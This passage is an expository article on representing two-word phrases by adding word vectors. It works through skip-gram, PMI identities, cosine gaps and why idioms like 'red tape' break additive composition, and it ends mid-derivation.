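# Adding word vectors to represent two-word phrases, and what idioms reveal about the method

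## Word vectors, phrase vectors and the distance between them

A word vector, also called an embedding, is a list of numbers, usually 50 to 1,000 of them, that a program computes from the text in which a word occurs. Words with related meanings get similar lists, so a program can compare meanings by arithmetic. Many applications also need vectors for phrases. The simplest method, called additive composition, is to add the vectors of the words in the phrase, so the vector for "tax rate" is the sum of the vectors for "tax" and "rate". This method ignores grammar and word order, and it handles idioms poorly. For example, "red tape" means tiresome bureaucracy, which has little to do with the usual meanings of "red" and "tape".

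A program can learn a vector for "red tape" directly by treating the phrase as one word. The distance between that vector and the sum of the vectors for "red" and "tape" measures how inaccurate the addition is.

### From neighbouring words to numbers

Word vectors rest on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words found in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace it to linguists of the 1950s, who noticed that synonyms such as "oculist" and "eye-doctor" turn up near the same words, "eye" and "examined" for instance. The textbook's own example is "ongchoi". Someone who has never met the word, but reads that people sauté ongchoi with garlic, serve it over rice and eat its leaves in salty sauces, will guess that it is a leafy green, because "spinach" and "chard" occur in sentences like that. (It is water spinach.)

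The simplest way to turn this into numbers is to count. In a table with a row for every word and a column for every possible neighbour, each cell holds the number of times the two occur within a few words of each other. In Jurafsky and Martin's counts from Wikipedia, "digital" appears near "computer" 1,670 times and near "pie" 5 times, while "cherry" appears near "computer" twice and near "pie" 442 times. Each row can be used as a word's vector, but it is as long as the vocabulary and mostly zeros.

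Skip-gram, one of the two models in the word2vec software, produces short vectors by prediction. It moves through a text one word at a time, treating the current word as the target and the words in a small window on either side as the contexts. In "a tablespoon of apricot jam, a pinch", with "apricot" as the target and a window of two, the contexts are "tablespoon", "of", "jam" and "a". The model stores two vectors for every word in the vocabulary, a target vector *w* for when the word is the target and a context vector *c* for when it is a context. It scores a pair by taking the inner product *w · c*, multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. A high score means the model predicts that the two words occur together.

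In the original objective, the program adjusts the vectors to maximise the average log probability of the real neighbours. Computing one such probability means summing over the whole vocabulary, often 100,000 to 10 million terms. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced it with a cheaper yes-or-no task called negative sampling. For each real pair the program draws *k* random "noise" words *n*, and adjusts the vectors to maximise

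log σ(*w · c*) + the sum, over the *k* noise words, of log σ(−*w · n*)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The left-hand term grows when the real neighbour scores high, the other when the noise words score low. Mikolov and colleagues found 5 to 20 noise words useful for small datasets and as few as 2 to 5 enough for large ones.

After training, most users keep the target vectors and discard the context vectors, so "word vector" normally means the target vector. FastText, a later extension of word2vec, keeps this training scheme but builds each word's vector from vectors for its character sequences.

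### What the inner product estimates

The skip-gram objective never mentions a measure of association between words, but it turns out to contain one. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how much more often two items occur together than they would if they were independent:

PMI(*w*, *c*) = log [ P(*w*, *c*) / (P(*w*) P(*c*)) ]

Suppose a text yields a million target–context pairs. "Tape" is the target in 1,000 of them and "adhesive" is the context in 2,000. If the two were independent, we would expect 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 pairs with both. If the text has 40, the ratio of actual to expected pairs is 20 and the PMI is log 20, about 3.0. A PMI of zero means the words are independent, and a negative PMI means they occur together less often than they would if they were independent.

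In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed what value of *w · c* is best for skip-gram with negative sampling. Take a single pair of words, and call its real count *N* and the count that independence predicts *E*. The pair turns up *N* times as a real example. It also turns up about *kE* times as noise, because the program draws *k* noise words for every real pair, in proportion to how common they are. Writing *x* for *w · c*, the pair therefore contributes

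*N* log σ(*x*) + *kE* log σ(−*x*)

to the objective. Setting the derivative to zero gives *N* σ(−*x*) = *kE* σ(*x*). Since σ(*x*)/σ(−*x*) equals e^*x*, it follows that e^*x* = *N*/(*kE*), and so

*w · c* = PMI(*w*, *c*) − log *k*

For "tape" and "adhesive" with *k* = 5, the ideal score is 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.4.

The derivation assumes that each pair's score can take its own best value, which requires vectors with a very large number of dimensions. Freyaldenhoven (2026), in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, restates the theorem with the condition that the dimension is unrestricted. Vectors used in practice have far fewer dimensions. Levy and Goldberg trained skip-gram on English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words, and with *k* = 1 the trained vectors missed the best possible value of the objective by 31.4% at 100 dimensions and by 7.4% at 1,000. Errors on frequent pairs affect the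 objective more than errors on rare ones, so training fits the rare pairs less well. That probably matters for phrases, because a phrase can never be more frequent than its rarest word.

Two papers from 2026 indicate how loose the fit is. Fan (2026), in *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings*, trained 100-dimensional vectors on the Brown Corpus and found that scores rose by about 0.70 for each unit of PMI, whereas the theorem predicts a rise of 1. The Brown Corpus has only about a million words, so the exact slope is not very reliable. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use a more careful version of the theorem, in which trained vectors capture the main components of a matrix that only approximates PMI. If *P* is the actual probability of a pair and *Q* is its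 probability under independence, each entry of the matrix is (*P* − *Q*) divided by the average of *P* and *Q*. For a pair twice as common as chance predicts, the entry is 0.67, close to the PMI of 0.69. For a pair twenty times as common, the entry is 1.8 and the PMI is 3.0. So "skip-gram factorises PMI" is a fair summary for mild associations but a rough one for strong ones. In both versions, a word's vector is a compressed record of which words occur near it more often than chance predicts.

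### Two vectors for one phrase

The composed vector of "red tape" is the sum of the word vectors for "red" and "tape". Some authors use the average instead.

Composing phrase vectors from word vectors is useful because most phrases are too rare to learn from directly. Tian, Okazaki and Inui (2015) report in *The Mechanism of Additive Composition* that about 16,000 words occur more than 200 times each in the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words. Those words could form 256 million ordered pairs, but only 46,000 two-word sequences occur that often.

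Where a phrase is common enough, a program can learn its vector directly. The recipe has two steps:

1. Go through the corpus and replace every "red tape" with the single token "red_tape". "They cut the red tape at city hall" becomes "They cut the red_tape at city hall".
2. Train skip-gram on the altered text in the usual way.

Training treats "red_tape" like any other word and fits its vector to its own neighbours, here "cut" and "city", which produces the observed phrase vector. Mikolov and colleagues learned vectors for millions of phrases this way, choosing the phrases with a simple formula based on counts. They wanted phrase vectors because the meanings of "Air" and "Canada" cannot easily be combined to give the airline. The word "observed" comes from earlier work on adjectives and nouns. *Nouns are vectors, adjectives are matrices* (Baroni and Zamparelli, 2010) compared the phrase vectors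 generated by its model with "corpus-observed" ones. Tian and colleagues call the observed vector the "natural" vector.

Merging "red tape" into the single token "red_tape" removes its occurrences from the counts for "red" and "tape", so the composed vector comes entirely from other uses of the two words, such as red paint and sticky tape. Tian and colleagues avoid this by leaving the text unchanged and treating the phrase as an extra target. In their sample sentence, which contains "your tax rate is generally less than that", the targets "tax", "rate" and "tax_rate" have nearly the same neighbours, which count towards all three. The composed vector then includes some of the phrase's own contexts, which should bring it closer to the observed vector. Two studies can therefore report different distances for the same phrase just because they counted contexts differently.

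### Measuring the gap

The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, the inner product divided by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a · b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The length |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in *a*. The cosine divides by length because frequent words tend to have longer vectors in count-based models, which inflates their raw inner products. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Using raw counts of three neighbouring words ("pie", "data" and "computer"), Jurafsky and Martin get a cosine of 0.996 between "digital" and "information", and 0.018 between "cherry" and "information".

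The cosine gap of a phrase is one minus the cosine similarity between its composed vector and its observed phrase vector. Here is one worked by hand, with invented vectors of three numbers each:

- "red" = (2, 3, 0) and "tape" = (0, 1, 4), so the composed vector is (2, 4, 4).
- The observed vector for "red_tape" is (2, −1, 2).
- The inner product is 2×2 + 4×(−1) + 4×2 = 8.
- The lengths are √(4 + 16 + 16) = 6 and √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3.
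- The cosine is 8 / (6 × 3) = 0.44, and the cosine gap is 0.56.

With the average instead of the sum, the composed vector is (1, 2, 2), whose length is 3. The inner product is 2 − 2 + 4 = 4, and the cosine is 4 / (3 × 3) = 0.44 again. Halving a vector halves both its length and its inner product with the other vector, so the cosine stays the same.

The sum and the average give the same cosine but different straight-line distances. The distance from (2, −1, 2) is 5.4 for the sum and 3.2 for the average. The choice therefore matters for the theory of Tian and colleagues, which concerns the straight-line distance from the average.

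### Two questions about where a sum lands

The best-known demonstrations of vector addition test whether the sum lands near an existing word or name that fits the description. This can be called the neighbour test, and it does not measure the cosine gap. Mikolov and colleagues added the vectors for "Russian" and "river" and listed the four nearest tokens: "Moscow", "Volga River", "upriver" and "Russia". "Czech" plus "currency" gave "koruna" first, and "Vietnam" plus "capital" gave "Hanoi".

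Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, analyse a similar case theoretically, in which "king" paraphrases "man" and "royal" together. For vectors that factorise PMI, they prove that the vector for "king" equals the sum of the vectors for "man" and "royal" plus explicit error terms. One error term measures how far the neighbours of "king" differ from the neighbours of "man" and "royal" when those two words occur together. The others come from statistical dependence between "man" and "royal".

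The phrase test, unlike the neighbour test, checks whether the sum of "red" and "tape" lies near the vector for the phrase "red_tape". A sum can pass the neighbour test and still fail this one. For example, the sum of "Russian" and "river" may lie near "Volga River", but the Russian River is in California. A token "Russian_River" would have neighbours such as "Sonoma" and "winery", and its vector could be far from the sum. Similarly, the sum of "red" and "tape" may well lie near a sensible word such as "ribbon" and still be a poor stand-in for the phrase.

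The phrase test is the main question about idioms, since the neighbour test never looks at the phrase's own vector.

Three terms describe what might make a phrase pass or fail. Compositionality is the degree to which a phrase's meaning follows from the meanings of its words. "Tax rate" is highly compositional. An idiom is a phrase whose meaning cannot be worked out from its words, such as "red tape". A collocation is a pair of words that occur together more often than chance predicts, whatever the pair means. "Olive oil" is a collocation, and its meaning is clear from its words.

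An idiom can also be a collocation, as "red tape" is. The words "red" and "tape" usually occur apart, so a large cosine distance between the phrase's vector and the sum of its word vectors could come from the idiomatic meaning or from the words' other uses.

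## The view that a sum combines the contexts of both words

The oldest argument for addition starts from the fact that skip-gram's scores are logarithms of probabilities, apart from some constants. Adding logarithms multiplies the underlying probabilities, so a context scores well with the sum of two word vectors only if it scores reasonably well with each word. On this view, the sum of "tax" and "rate" represents the contexts where both words fit, which should be roughly the contexts where "tax rate" occurs.

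### Adding vectors multiplies probabilities

In skip-gram's original objective, the probability of finding the context *c* near the word *w* is

p(*c* | *w*) = e^(*w · c*) / Z(*w*)

where Z(*w*) is the number that makes the probabilities of all contexts add up to 1. Putting the sum of two word vectors in place of *w* gives

e^((*w*₁ + *w*₂) · *c*) = e^(*w*₁ · *c*) × e^(*w*₂ · *c*) = Z(*w*₁) Z(*w*₂) × p(*c* | *w*₁) × p(*c* | *w*₂)

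Neither Z depends on the context, so the sum ranks contexts by the product of their probabilities near the two words. Mikolov and colleagues compared this product to a logical AND, since it is high only when both words make the context likely. They reasoned that if "Volga River" often appears in the same sentences as "Russian" and "river", its vector should be close to the sum of the vectors for those two words.

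Some invented probabilities show how this works, and also where it goes wrong:

| Context | Probability near "Russian" | Probability near "river" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Moscow" | 0.010 | 0.0002 | 0.000002 |
| "boat" | 0.0005 | 0.006 | 0.000003 |
| "Volga" | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.00002 |
| "the" | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.003 |

"Volga" scores well above "Moscow" and "boat", because each of those is likely near only one of the two words. But "the" scores 150 times as high as "Volga", because it is likely near every word.

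Mikolov and colleagues gave little evidence for this argument. They listed the four nearest tokens for each of five sums and reported no overall score. Many of the results are impressive. All four tokens nearest to "German" plus "airlines" were versions of "Lufthansa", and the list for "French" plus "actress" began with Juliette Binoche. But the sums don't always act as an AND. The list for "Czech" plus "currency" includes "Polish zolty", which is a currency but not Czech, and "CTK", the Czech news agency, which is Czech but not a currency.

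### The case in which the sum is exact

Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017), in *Skip-Gram – Zipf + Uniform = Vector Additivity*, turned the AND argument into a theorem, and the theorem deals with the problem of "the". They define a paraphrase of two words as the word whose neighbours are distributed as nearly as possible like the neighbours of the two words together. They measure nearness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution *Q* is from another, *P*:

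KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = the sum, over all contexts *c*, of P(*c*) log [P(*c*) / Q(*c*)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

The theorem needs two assumptions. One is the skip-gram formula above. The other says how to work out what occurs near two words from what occurs near each:

p(*c* | *w*₁, *w*₂) = p(*c* | *w*₁) × p(*c* | *w*₂) / (p(*c*) × constant)

This follows from Bayes' rule if the two words are independent once the context is known. For example, when "bureaucracy" is nearby, also seeing "red" should not change the chance of seeing "tape". Skip-gram treats the neighbours of a word as independent of each other, so Gittens and colleagues could prove that this independence holds within the model. It need not hold in real text, and for "red tape" it clearly doesn't.

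Dividing by p(*c*) keeps "the" from ranking above "Volga" just because it is common. If "the" makes up 5% of the text and "Volga" 0.001%, dividing the products in the table by these frequencies gives 0.06 for "the" and 2 for "Volga".

Under the two assumptions, the distribution of neighbours near both words is proportional to e^((*w*₁ + *w*₂) · *c*) / p(*c*). If every word in the vocabulary were equally common, p(*c*) would be constant and would drop out, leaving exactly the distribution that skip-gram would generate from a word whose vector was *w*₁ + *w*₂. The KL divergence would then be zero, and the paraphrase's vector would be the sum.

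When word frequencies differ, the sum is generally not the best vector for the phrase. Gittens and colleagues prove that the best vector is the one whose expected context vector matches the expected context vector near both words. Finding it requires solving a system of non-linear equations.

Real word frequencies are far from equal. They roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. Gittens and colleagues concede that the assumption of equal frequencies is unrealistic, but defend it by pointing out that addition works better when training flattens the frequencies.

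That flattening is a standard step in word2vec called subsampling. Mikolov and colleagues discarded each occurrence of a word with probability 1 − √(*t*/*f*), where *f* is the word's share of the text and *t* is about 0.00001. A word that makes up 5% of the text keeps about one occurrence in 71. Subsampling reduces its frequency from 5,000 times that of a word with a share of 0.001% to about 71 times.

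With 15 noise words, subsampling raised accuracy on phrase analogies from 27% to 42%, while accuracy on single-word analogies stayed at 61%. A typical phrase analogy is "Montreal is to Montreal Canadiens as Toronto is to Toronto Maple Leafs." Neither test compares a phrase with the sum of its words, so these results support the theorem only loosely.

### An identity for two-word phrases

Most word2vec vectors come from negative sampling, whose scores estimate PMI. PMI can be written as log [p(*c* | *w*) / p(*c*)], so it already contains the division by p(*c*). In the invented figures above, "the" has a PMI of 0 with "Russian" and 0.18 with "river", while "Volga" has about 6 with each. With PMI, the equal-frequency assumption is unnecessary, and the dependence between the two words determines whether addition works.

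Allen and Hospedales worked this out for sets of words in general. For a two-word phrase the derivation takes a few lines. PMI is symmetric, so it can also be written as log [p(*w* | *c*) / p(*w*)], which is how much more common the word is near *c* than overall. Subtract the two words' PMIs from the phrase's:

PMI(phrase, *c*) − PMI(*w*₁, *c*) − PMI(*w*₂, *c*)

= log [p(phrase | *c*) / p(phrase)] − log [p(*w*₁ | *c*) / p(*w*₁)] − log [p(*w*₂ | *c*) / p(*w*₂)]

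= log [p(phrase | *c*) / (p(*w*₁ | *c*) p(*w*₂ | *c*))] − log [p(phrase) / (p(*w*₁) p(*w*₂))]

Call the first of these logarithms s(*c*) and the second t. Then

PMI(phrase, *c*) = PMI(*w*₁, *c*) + PMI(*w*₂, *c*) + s(*c*) − t

This follows from algebra alone, so it holds for every phrase in every text, including idioms. The term t measures how strongly the two words attract each other in the text as a whole, and s(*c*) measures the same attraction among the words that occur near *c*. Addition is exact when s(*c*) = t for every context *c*, meaning that the two words attract each other as strongly near each context as they do in the whole text.

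In Allen and Hospedales' version, the paraphrase error is the mismatch between the neighbours of "king" and those of "man" and "royal" together. For a two-word phrase this error is zero, because the phrase is being compared with itself.

"Red tape" shows what happens when s(*c*) varies. All the probabilities in this table are invented:

| | In the whole text | Near "bureaucracy" | Near "scissors" |
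|---|---|---|---|
| p(red) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| p(tape) | 0.0001 | 0.0045 | 0.003 |
| p(red tape) | 0.000001 | 0.004 | 0.000002 |
| PMI of "red" + PMI of "tape" | | 5.42 | 4.09 |
| PMI of "red tape" | | 8.29 | 0.69 |
| s(*c*) − t | | +2.88 | −3.40 |

Near "bureaucracy", "red" is 5 times as common as usual and "tape" 45 times, so the sum is log 5 + log 45 = 5.42. The phrase "red tape" is 4,000 times as common as usual there, and log 4,000 is 8.29. Near "scissors", "red" is twice as common as usual and "tape" 30 times, so the sum is log 2 + log 30 = 4.09. "Red tape" is twice as common as usual there, and log 2 is 0.69.

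The term t is log 10, or 2.30, in both columns, because the phrase is ten times as common as two independent words would make it. The term s(*c*) is 5.18 near "bureaucracy" and −1.10 near "scissors", so the two words form the phrase far more often than independent words would in the first context and less often in the second. The sum therefore gives "bureaucracy" and "scissors" almost the same score, although the phrase is closely associated with the first and has little to do with the second.

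The figures above include occurrences of "red tape" in the counts for "red" and "tape". Merging the phrase into a single token removes them. Near "bureaucracy", the probability of "red" then falls from 0.005 to 0.001, and that of "tape" from 0.0045 to 0.0005. The sum of the two PMIs drops from 5.42 to about 1.6, while the phrase's PMI stays at about 8.3. Near "scissors", almost nothing changes. So when an idiom accounts for a large share of its words' occurrences in one kind of text, merging it can more than double the error there.

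### Errors that the cosine does not register

Allen and Hospedales point out that, for a single paraphrase, s(*c*) and t have no obvious relation to each other and could cancel only by chance. That would be a problem for phrases, since t is never zero for a collocation. But the cosine ignores length, so a phrase can have a large error and still have no cosine gap.

If two words occur only in the phrase, as "Hong" and "Kong" nearly do, both words and the phrase have the same probability in every context. Each word then has the same PMI as the phrase, so the sum is twice the phrase's PMI. The error s(*c*) − t is as large as the phrase's PMI, but the sum points in the same direction as the phrase vector, and the average equals the phrase vector. Tian and colleagues' bound on the error of the average builds on cases like this one.

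Word2vec's vectors also contain the shift of −log *k*, where *k* is the number of noise words. The sum includes the shift twice and the phrase vector includes it once, so the shift makes the sum too low by log *k* in every context, or 1.61 when *k* = 5. In the example, the phrase's ideal scores become 6.68 for "bureaucracy" and −0.92 for "scissors", and the sum's become 2.20 and 0.88. Unlike the mismatch in s(*c*), this part of the error is the same for all phrases, so it should be possible to remove.

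The sum also leans towards the rarer of the two words, as Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018) proved in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*. They measure the similarity of two words as their PMI plus the logarithm of their joint probability, and show that the squared distance between two vectors falls linearly as this similarity rises. The distance from the sum to "red" is the length of the vector for "tape", which in their theory depends only on how common "tape" is. With the invented frequencies above, the sum's similarity to "red" is log 0.0001 = −9.2 plus a constant, and its similarity to "tape" is log 0.001 = −6.9 plus the same constant. The sum is therefore closer to "tape", the rarer word.

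This is usually an advantage. The rarer word tends to be more informative, and some methods of combining word vectors are designed to give common words less weight. However, the proof needs two strong conditions: the vectors must reproduce PMI exactly, and each word's context vector must be a scaled copy of its target vector. Allen and Hospedales argue that the two sets of vectors can't be identical given the PMI tables of real text, and scaled copies have the same problem.

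### Centring the vectors first

Naito, Yokoi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Additive Compositionality*, found a simple way to remove the shared part of the error. Their starting point is that word2vec does not draw noise words strictly in proportion to frequency. Mikolov and colleagues got better results by raising frequencies to the power 3/4, which makes rare words turn up as noise more often. If q(*c*) is the probability of drawing *c* as noise, the ideal score is

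*w · c* = PMI(*w*, *c*) − log *k* − log [q(*c*) / p(*c*)]

The last two terms form an offset that depends on the context but not on the word. A composed vector contains this offset twice, so the error now varies in size with the context.

The remedy is to compute the average of all word vectors, weighted by how common each word is, and subtract it from every vector. The offset for a context is the same for every word, so it is also the same for the average, and the subtraction cancels it. This leaves PMI(*w*, *c*) minus the average PMI that *c* has with all words. Naito and colleagues do the same to the context vectors, and prove that the remaining errors shrink with the square of the largest PMI in the table. This guarantee is only useful if all PMIs are well below 1, which isn't true of real text. On a sample of Wikipedia, though, the inner products of the centred vectors were much closer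 to PMI than those of the original vectors.

The method also works for GloVe, another program for learning word vectors. GloVe fits inner products to the logarithms of co-occurrence counts and learns separate constants for each word. Centring removes those constants in the same way.

For the phrase test, Naito and colleagues trained 300-dimensional vectors on 2.1 billion words of Wikipedia, after replacing phrases such as "card game" with single tokens. For each phrase, they ranked the whole vocabulary by cosine similarity to the sum of the two word vectors and recorded the rank of the phrase's own vector. Frequency-weighted centring raised the share of phrases in the top 10 by a factor of 1.7 for skip-gram, and the share in the top 100 by a factor of 3.5 for GloVe.

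They used ranks instead of raw cosines because a cosine of 0.6 between the sum and the phrase means little if hundreds of other words have the same cosine with the sum. This can happen when all the vectors lie in a narrow cone.

The test set limits what we can conclude about idioms from these gains. Naito and colleagues took the phrases from three collections with human ratings of compositionality and kept only those rated 3 or higher, because they considered the others unsuitable for an experiment on addition. So the gains are for phrases that addition ought to handle. There is also little reason to expect centring to correct the error for "red tape". Centring subtracts the same vector from every word, but that error is positive in one context and negative in another because of what the phrase means.

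Another test in the same paper represented each sentence by the sum of its word vectors and checked the results against human judgements of how similar the sentences are. On the 2016 edition of that test, centring raised the correlation with those judgements from 0.55 to 0.65 for skip-gram and from 0.33 to 0.51 for GloVe. It also raised the correlation for BERT, a 2018 neural network that reads whole sentences, from 0.60 to 0.69.

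Results were much weaker when the target was a single word, as in "Thailand" plus "capital" equals "Bangkok". Naito and colleagues scored this by the mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the rank of the right answer, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first. Centring raised the score for skip-gram from 0.028 to 0.071, and the best score for any method was 0.078, for GloVe. A method that always ranked the right answer thirteenth would score about the same, so the famous examples of vector addition evidently work better than most.

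Naito and colleagues also worked out which vector operation corresponds to OR. If a word has two meanings, as "case" can mean a box or an instance, its vector should be the average of the two meanings' vectors, weighted by how often each occurs. They tested this by inventing 500 ambiguous words, for example replacing every "apple" and every "banana" in a copy of the text with "apple_OR_banana". The trained vector for an invented word had a mean cosine similarity of 0.94 with the weighted average for skip-gram, and was almost always the weighted average's nearest neighbour among 2 million words.

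This result matters for idioms because "tape" is in effect ambiguous. It sometimes occurs in "red tape" and otherwise refers to sticky or magnetic tape. In the invented figures above, the phrase accounts for 1% of the occurrences of "tape" and 0.1% of those of "red". If the OR formula holds, 99% of the vector for "tape" comes from its other uses, so adding the two vectors recovers hardly any of the bureaucratic meaning.

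### Do paraphrases explain anything?

The strongest empirical challenge to this line of theory concerns analogies. Allen and Hospedales explain why "king" − "man" + "woman" lands near "queen" by saying that the pair "king" and "woman" paraphrases the pair "man" and "queen", so the same words should occur near both pairs. Fournier and Dunbar (2021) tested this in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* by counting the words that occur near each pair.

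Fournier and Dunbar used a 100-million-character sample of Wikipedia and windows of five words. Only 16% of the pairs that the explanation needs ever occurred together in a window, yet word2vec trained on the same text with the same window solved analogies at the usual rate. Where the pairs did occur together, they ranked 100 million possible pairs by how closely their neighbours matched. The pair that the theory calls a paraphrase should have been near the top, but its average rank was between about 727,000 and 52 million, depending on the type of analogy.

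This is a serious problem for analogies, but most of it doesn't carry over to phrases. "King" and "woman" don't need to occur side by side, but a phrase must occur many times in the text to have an observed vector. The error that Fournier and Dunbar found too large is the mismatch between one pair's neighbours and the other's, and this term disappears when the target is the phrase itself. The identity for "red tape" also holds for any counts, since it is only algebra.

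However, they also found that the dependence errors, the equivalents of s(*c*) and t, were much larger than the paraphrase error. Across types of analogy, the paraphrase error vectors had lengths of 97 to 432, and the combined dependence errors had lengths of 514 to 1,302. In an analogy, the dependence errors come in pairs with opposite signs, so they can partly cancel. A phrase has no second pair to cancel against, so these large errors are a problem for phrase addition.

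The exact sizes of the errors may be misleading. Fournier and Dunbar replaced the logarithm of zero with the logarithm of 10^−15, about −34.5, so each context with a missing count greatly increases the length. A larger text would have fewer missing counts and probably smaller errors.

They also tested an assumption that phrase addition does need. Sums of PMI values carry over to sums of vectors only if the vectors are roughly a linear function of the PMI values. For the 10,000 most common words, the average correlation between the actual word2vec vector and the linear prediction was 0.64. For "king", one of the best-predicted words, it was 0.83. The linear relationship therefore exists but is loose, even though they chose settings that bring word2vec as close as possible to a direct factorisation of PMI.

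### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Newer work helps explain why that link is loose. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) replaced the word2vec objective with a close approximation that they could solve exactly. Their solution shows that training learns the main directions of variation of a matrix one at a time, from strongest to weakest, until it has used all the available dimensions. On Wikipedia, the strongest directions corresponded to recognisable topics, and the vectors behaved much like those of real word2vec.

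The matrix is the approximation to PMI from their later work on symmetry, with entries of (*P* − *Q*) divided by the average of *P* and *Q*. In the solution, each word's vector is a fixed linear function of its row in the matrix. If the row for a phrase were the sum of the rows for its words, the vectors would also add up exactly, however few dimensions they had, so the remaining question is whether the rows add up.

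For PMI the answer was the identity above. For this matrix it is different, because its entries can never exceed 2. Karkada and colleagues show in the later paper that PMI equals the entry *x* plus *x*³/12 plus smaller terms, so the two part company for strong associations, and idioms are full of those. In the "red tape" example:

- Near "bureaucracy", the entries are 1.33 for "red" and 1.91 for "tape", which sum to 3.25. The phrase, though 4,000 times as common as usual, only gets 2.00.
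- Near "scissors", the entries are 0.67 and 1.87, which sum to 2.54. The phrase gets 0.67.

With PMI, the sum was too low near "bureaucracy". Here it is too high, and the average, 1.62, is closer. The same would happen with a perfectly transparent phrase. If both words are strongly tied to a context, each word and the phrase have entries near 2, so the sum is about double what it should be. Doubling the whole vector doesn't change the cosine, but the mismatch near "scissors" does, because the sum is high there even though the phrase rarely occurs in that context. The real word2vec objective differs somewhat from the simplified one, so these numbers are only a guide, but they suggest that PMI overstates how much an idiom's most characteristic contexts contribute to its vector.

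*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from an overlapping group, offers an explanation for why the rows add up. It describes each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and feminine or not, coded as +1 and −1, and assumes that each attribute affects a word's contexts independently of the others. Under this assumption, the probabilities multiply across attributes, so the PMIs add. Each word's vector is then a constant plus a linear function of its attributes, and analogies hold exactly.

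In simulations, analogies still worked despite random noise in the table and the random removal of 85% of the words. On Wikipedia, accuracy barely fell when the researchers deleted the entries for all the pairs that an analogy uses, such as "king" with "queen". That fits Fournier and Dunbar's finding that analogies work in text where the relevant pairs never appear together.

The attribute model proves less about phrases than about analogies. An analogy also subtracts one word's attributes, so the result is again a list of +1s and −1s. The sum of two words has +2 or −2 where their attributes agree and 0 where they differ, and no word or phrase has such a list. The sum still points in roughly the right direction. For example, suppose there are eight equally important attributes and the two words agree on six. If the phrase keeps those six, its cosine with the sum is 0.87 once the constant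 has been removed, whatever values the phrase takes on the other two.

This fails for idioms, which reverse attributes that their words share. "Red" and "tape" both describe visible things, but bureaucratic "red tape" is invisible. If the phrase reverses one of the six shared attributes, the cosine falls from 0.87 to 0.58, and if it reverses two, to 0.29. Korchinski and colleagues say their model leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and the same applies to a word like "tape".

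Researchers have since found a related additive structure in larger language models. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) traces it to representations that store each item together with its position and add up the results. In one experiment on models trained on short sequences of digits, the vector for 2 1 7, minus the vector for 3 1 0, plus the vector for 3 5 0, should give the vector for 2 5 7, because the arithmetic works out separately in each position. The right sequence ranked first 99.2% of the time. Plain addition of word vectors ignores word order, so it gives "horse race" and "race horse" the same vector, although they mean different things and neither is an idiom.

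## The view that a sum works best for words that often occur together

The PMI identity makes addition exact when the association between two words is equally strong in every context, for example when the words are independent. Tian and colleagues proved a seemingly opposite result, that the more exclusively two words occur together, the closer the average of their vectors must be to the phrase vector.

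### Contexts inside and outside the phrase

Suppose "tax" occurs 1,000 times in a text, 100 of them in "tax rate" and the rest in phrases like "income tax" and "tax return". A tenth of the words near "tax" then come from occurrences of "tax rate", so for any context word *c*

p(*c* | "tax") = 0.9 × p(*c* | "tax" elsewhere) + 0.1 × p(*c* | "tax rate")

A word's exclusivity is the share of its occurrences that fall inside the phrase, here 10%. The theory uses the share that falls outside the phrase, written *a* for the first word and *b* for the second. Here *a* is 0.9.

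The equation is not quite exact, because "rate" is a context of "tax" in "tax rate" but not of the phrase. Tian and colleagues use windows of five words on each side of a single word and four on each side of a phrase, so that most of the other contexts match.

Their vectors contain one number for each context word, F(p + 1/*n*) minus some constants. Here p is the probability of that context word near the target, *n* is the size of the vocabulary, and F is a function such as the logarithm. With the logarithm and suitable constants, the numbers are smoothed PMI values. The logarithm of a mixture isn't usually the mixture of the logarithms. But for rare context words p is much smaller than 1/*n*, and over such a short range F is almost a straight line. The vectors therefore mix in about the same proportions as the probabilities:

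- vector for "tax" = *a*A + (1 − *a*)P
- vector for "rate" = *b*B + (1 − *b*)P

The vector for "tax" mixes P, the vector for "tax rate", with A, the vector for "tax" in its other uses. The vector for "rate" likewise mixes P with B, the vector for "rate" in its other uses. Averaging the two word vectors keeps the shared part P, while A and B tend to cancel because they come from unrelated text.

The straight-line approximation is poor for an idiom's most characteristic contexts. In the invented figures for "red tape", the PMI of "tape" with "bureaucracy" is log 45, or 3.8. Averaging the PMI for the phrase (8.3) and for the other uses of "tape" (1.6), weighted 1% and 99%, gives only 1.7. So the vector for "tape" reflects its link with "bureaucracy" more strongly than the phrase's 1% share would suggest. Tian and colleagues prove that the total error from this approximation vanishes as the vocabulary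 grows, since the rare contexts increasingly outweigh the rest, but the error may still matter for a real vocabulary.

### A limit on the distance

Subtracting the average of the two word vectors from P leaves an error of

½ [(*a* + *b*)P − *a*A − *b*B]

Tian and colleagues scale the vectors so that phrase vectors have an average length of 1, and prove that in the limit nearly all of P, A and B have that length. The squared length of the error is then

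¼ [(*a* + *b*)² + *a*² + *b*²] − ½(*a* + *b*)(*a* A·P + *b* B·P) + ½*ab* A·B

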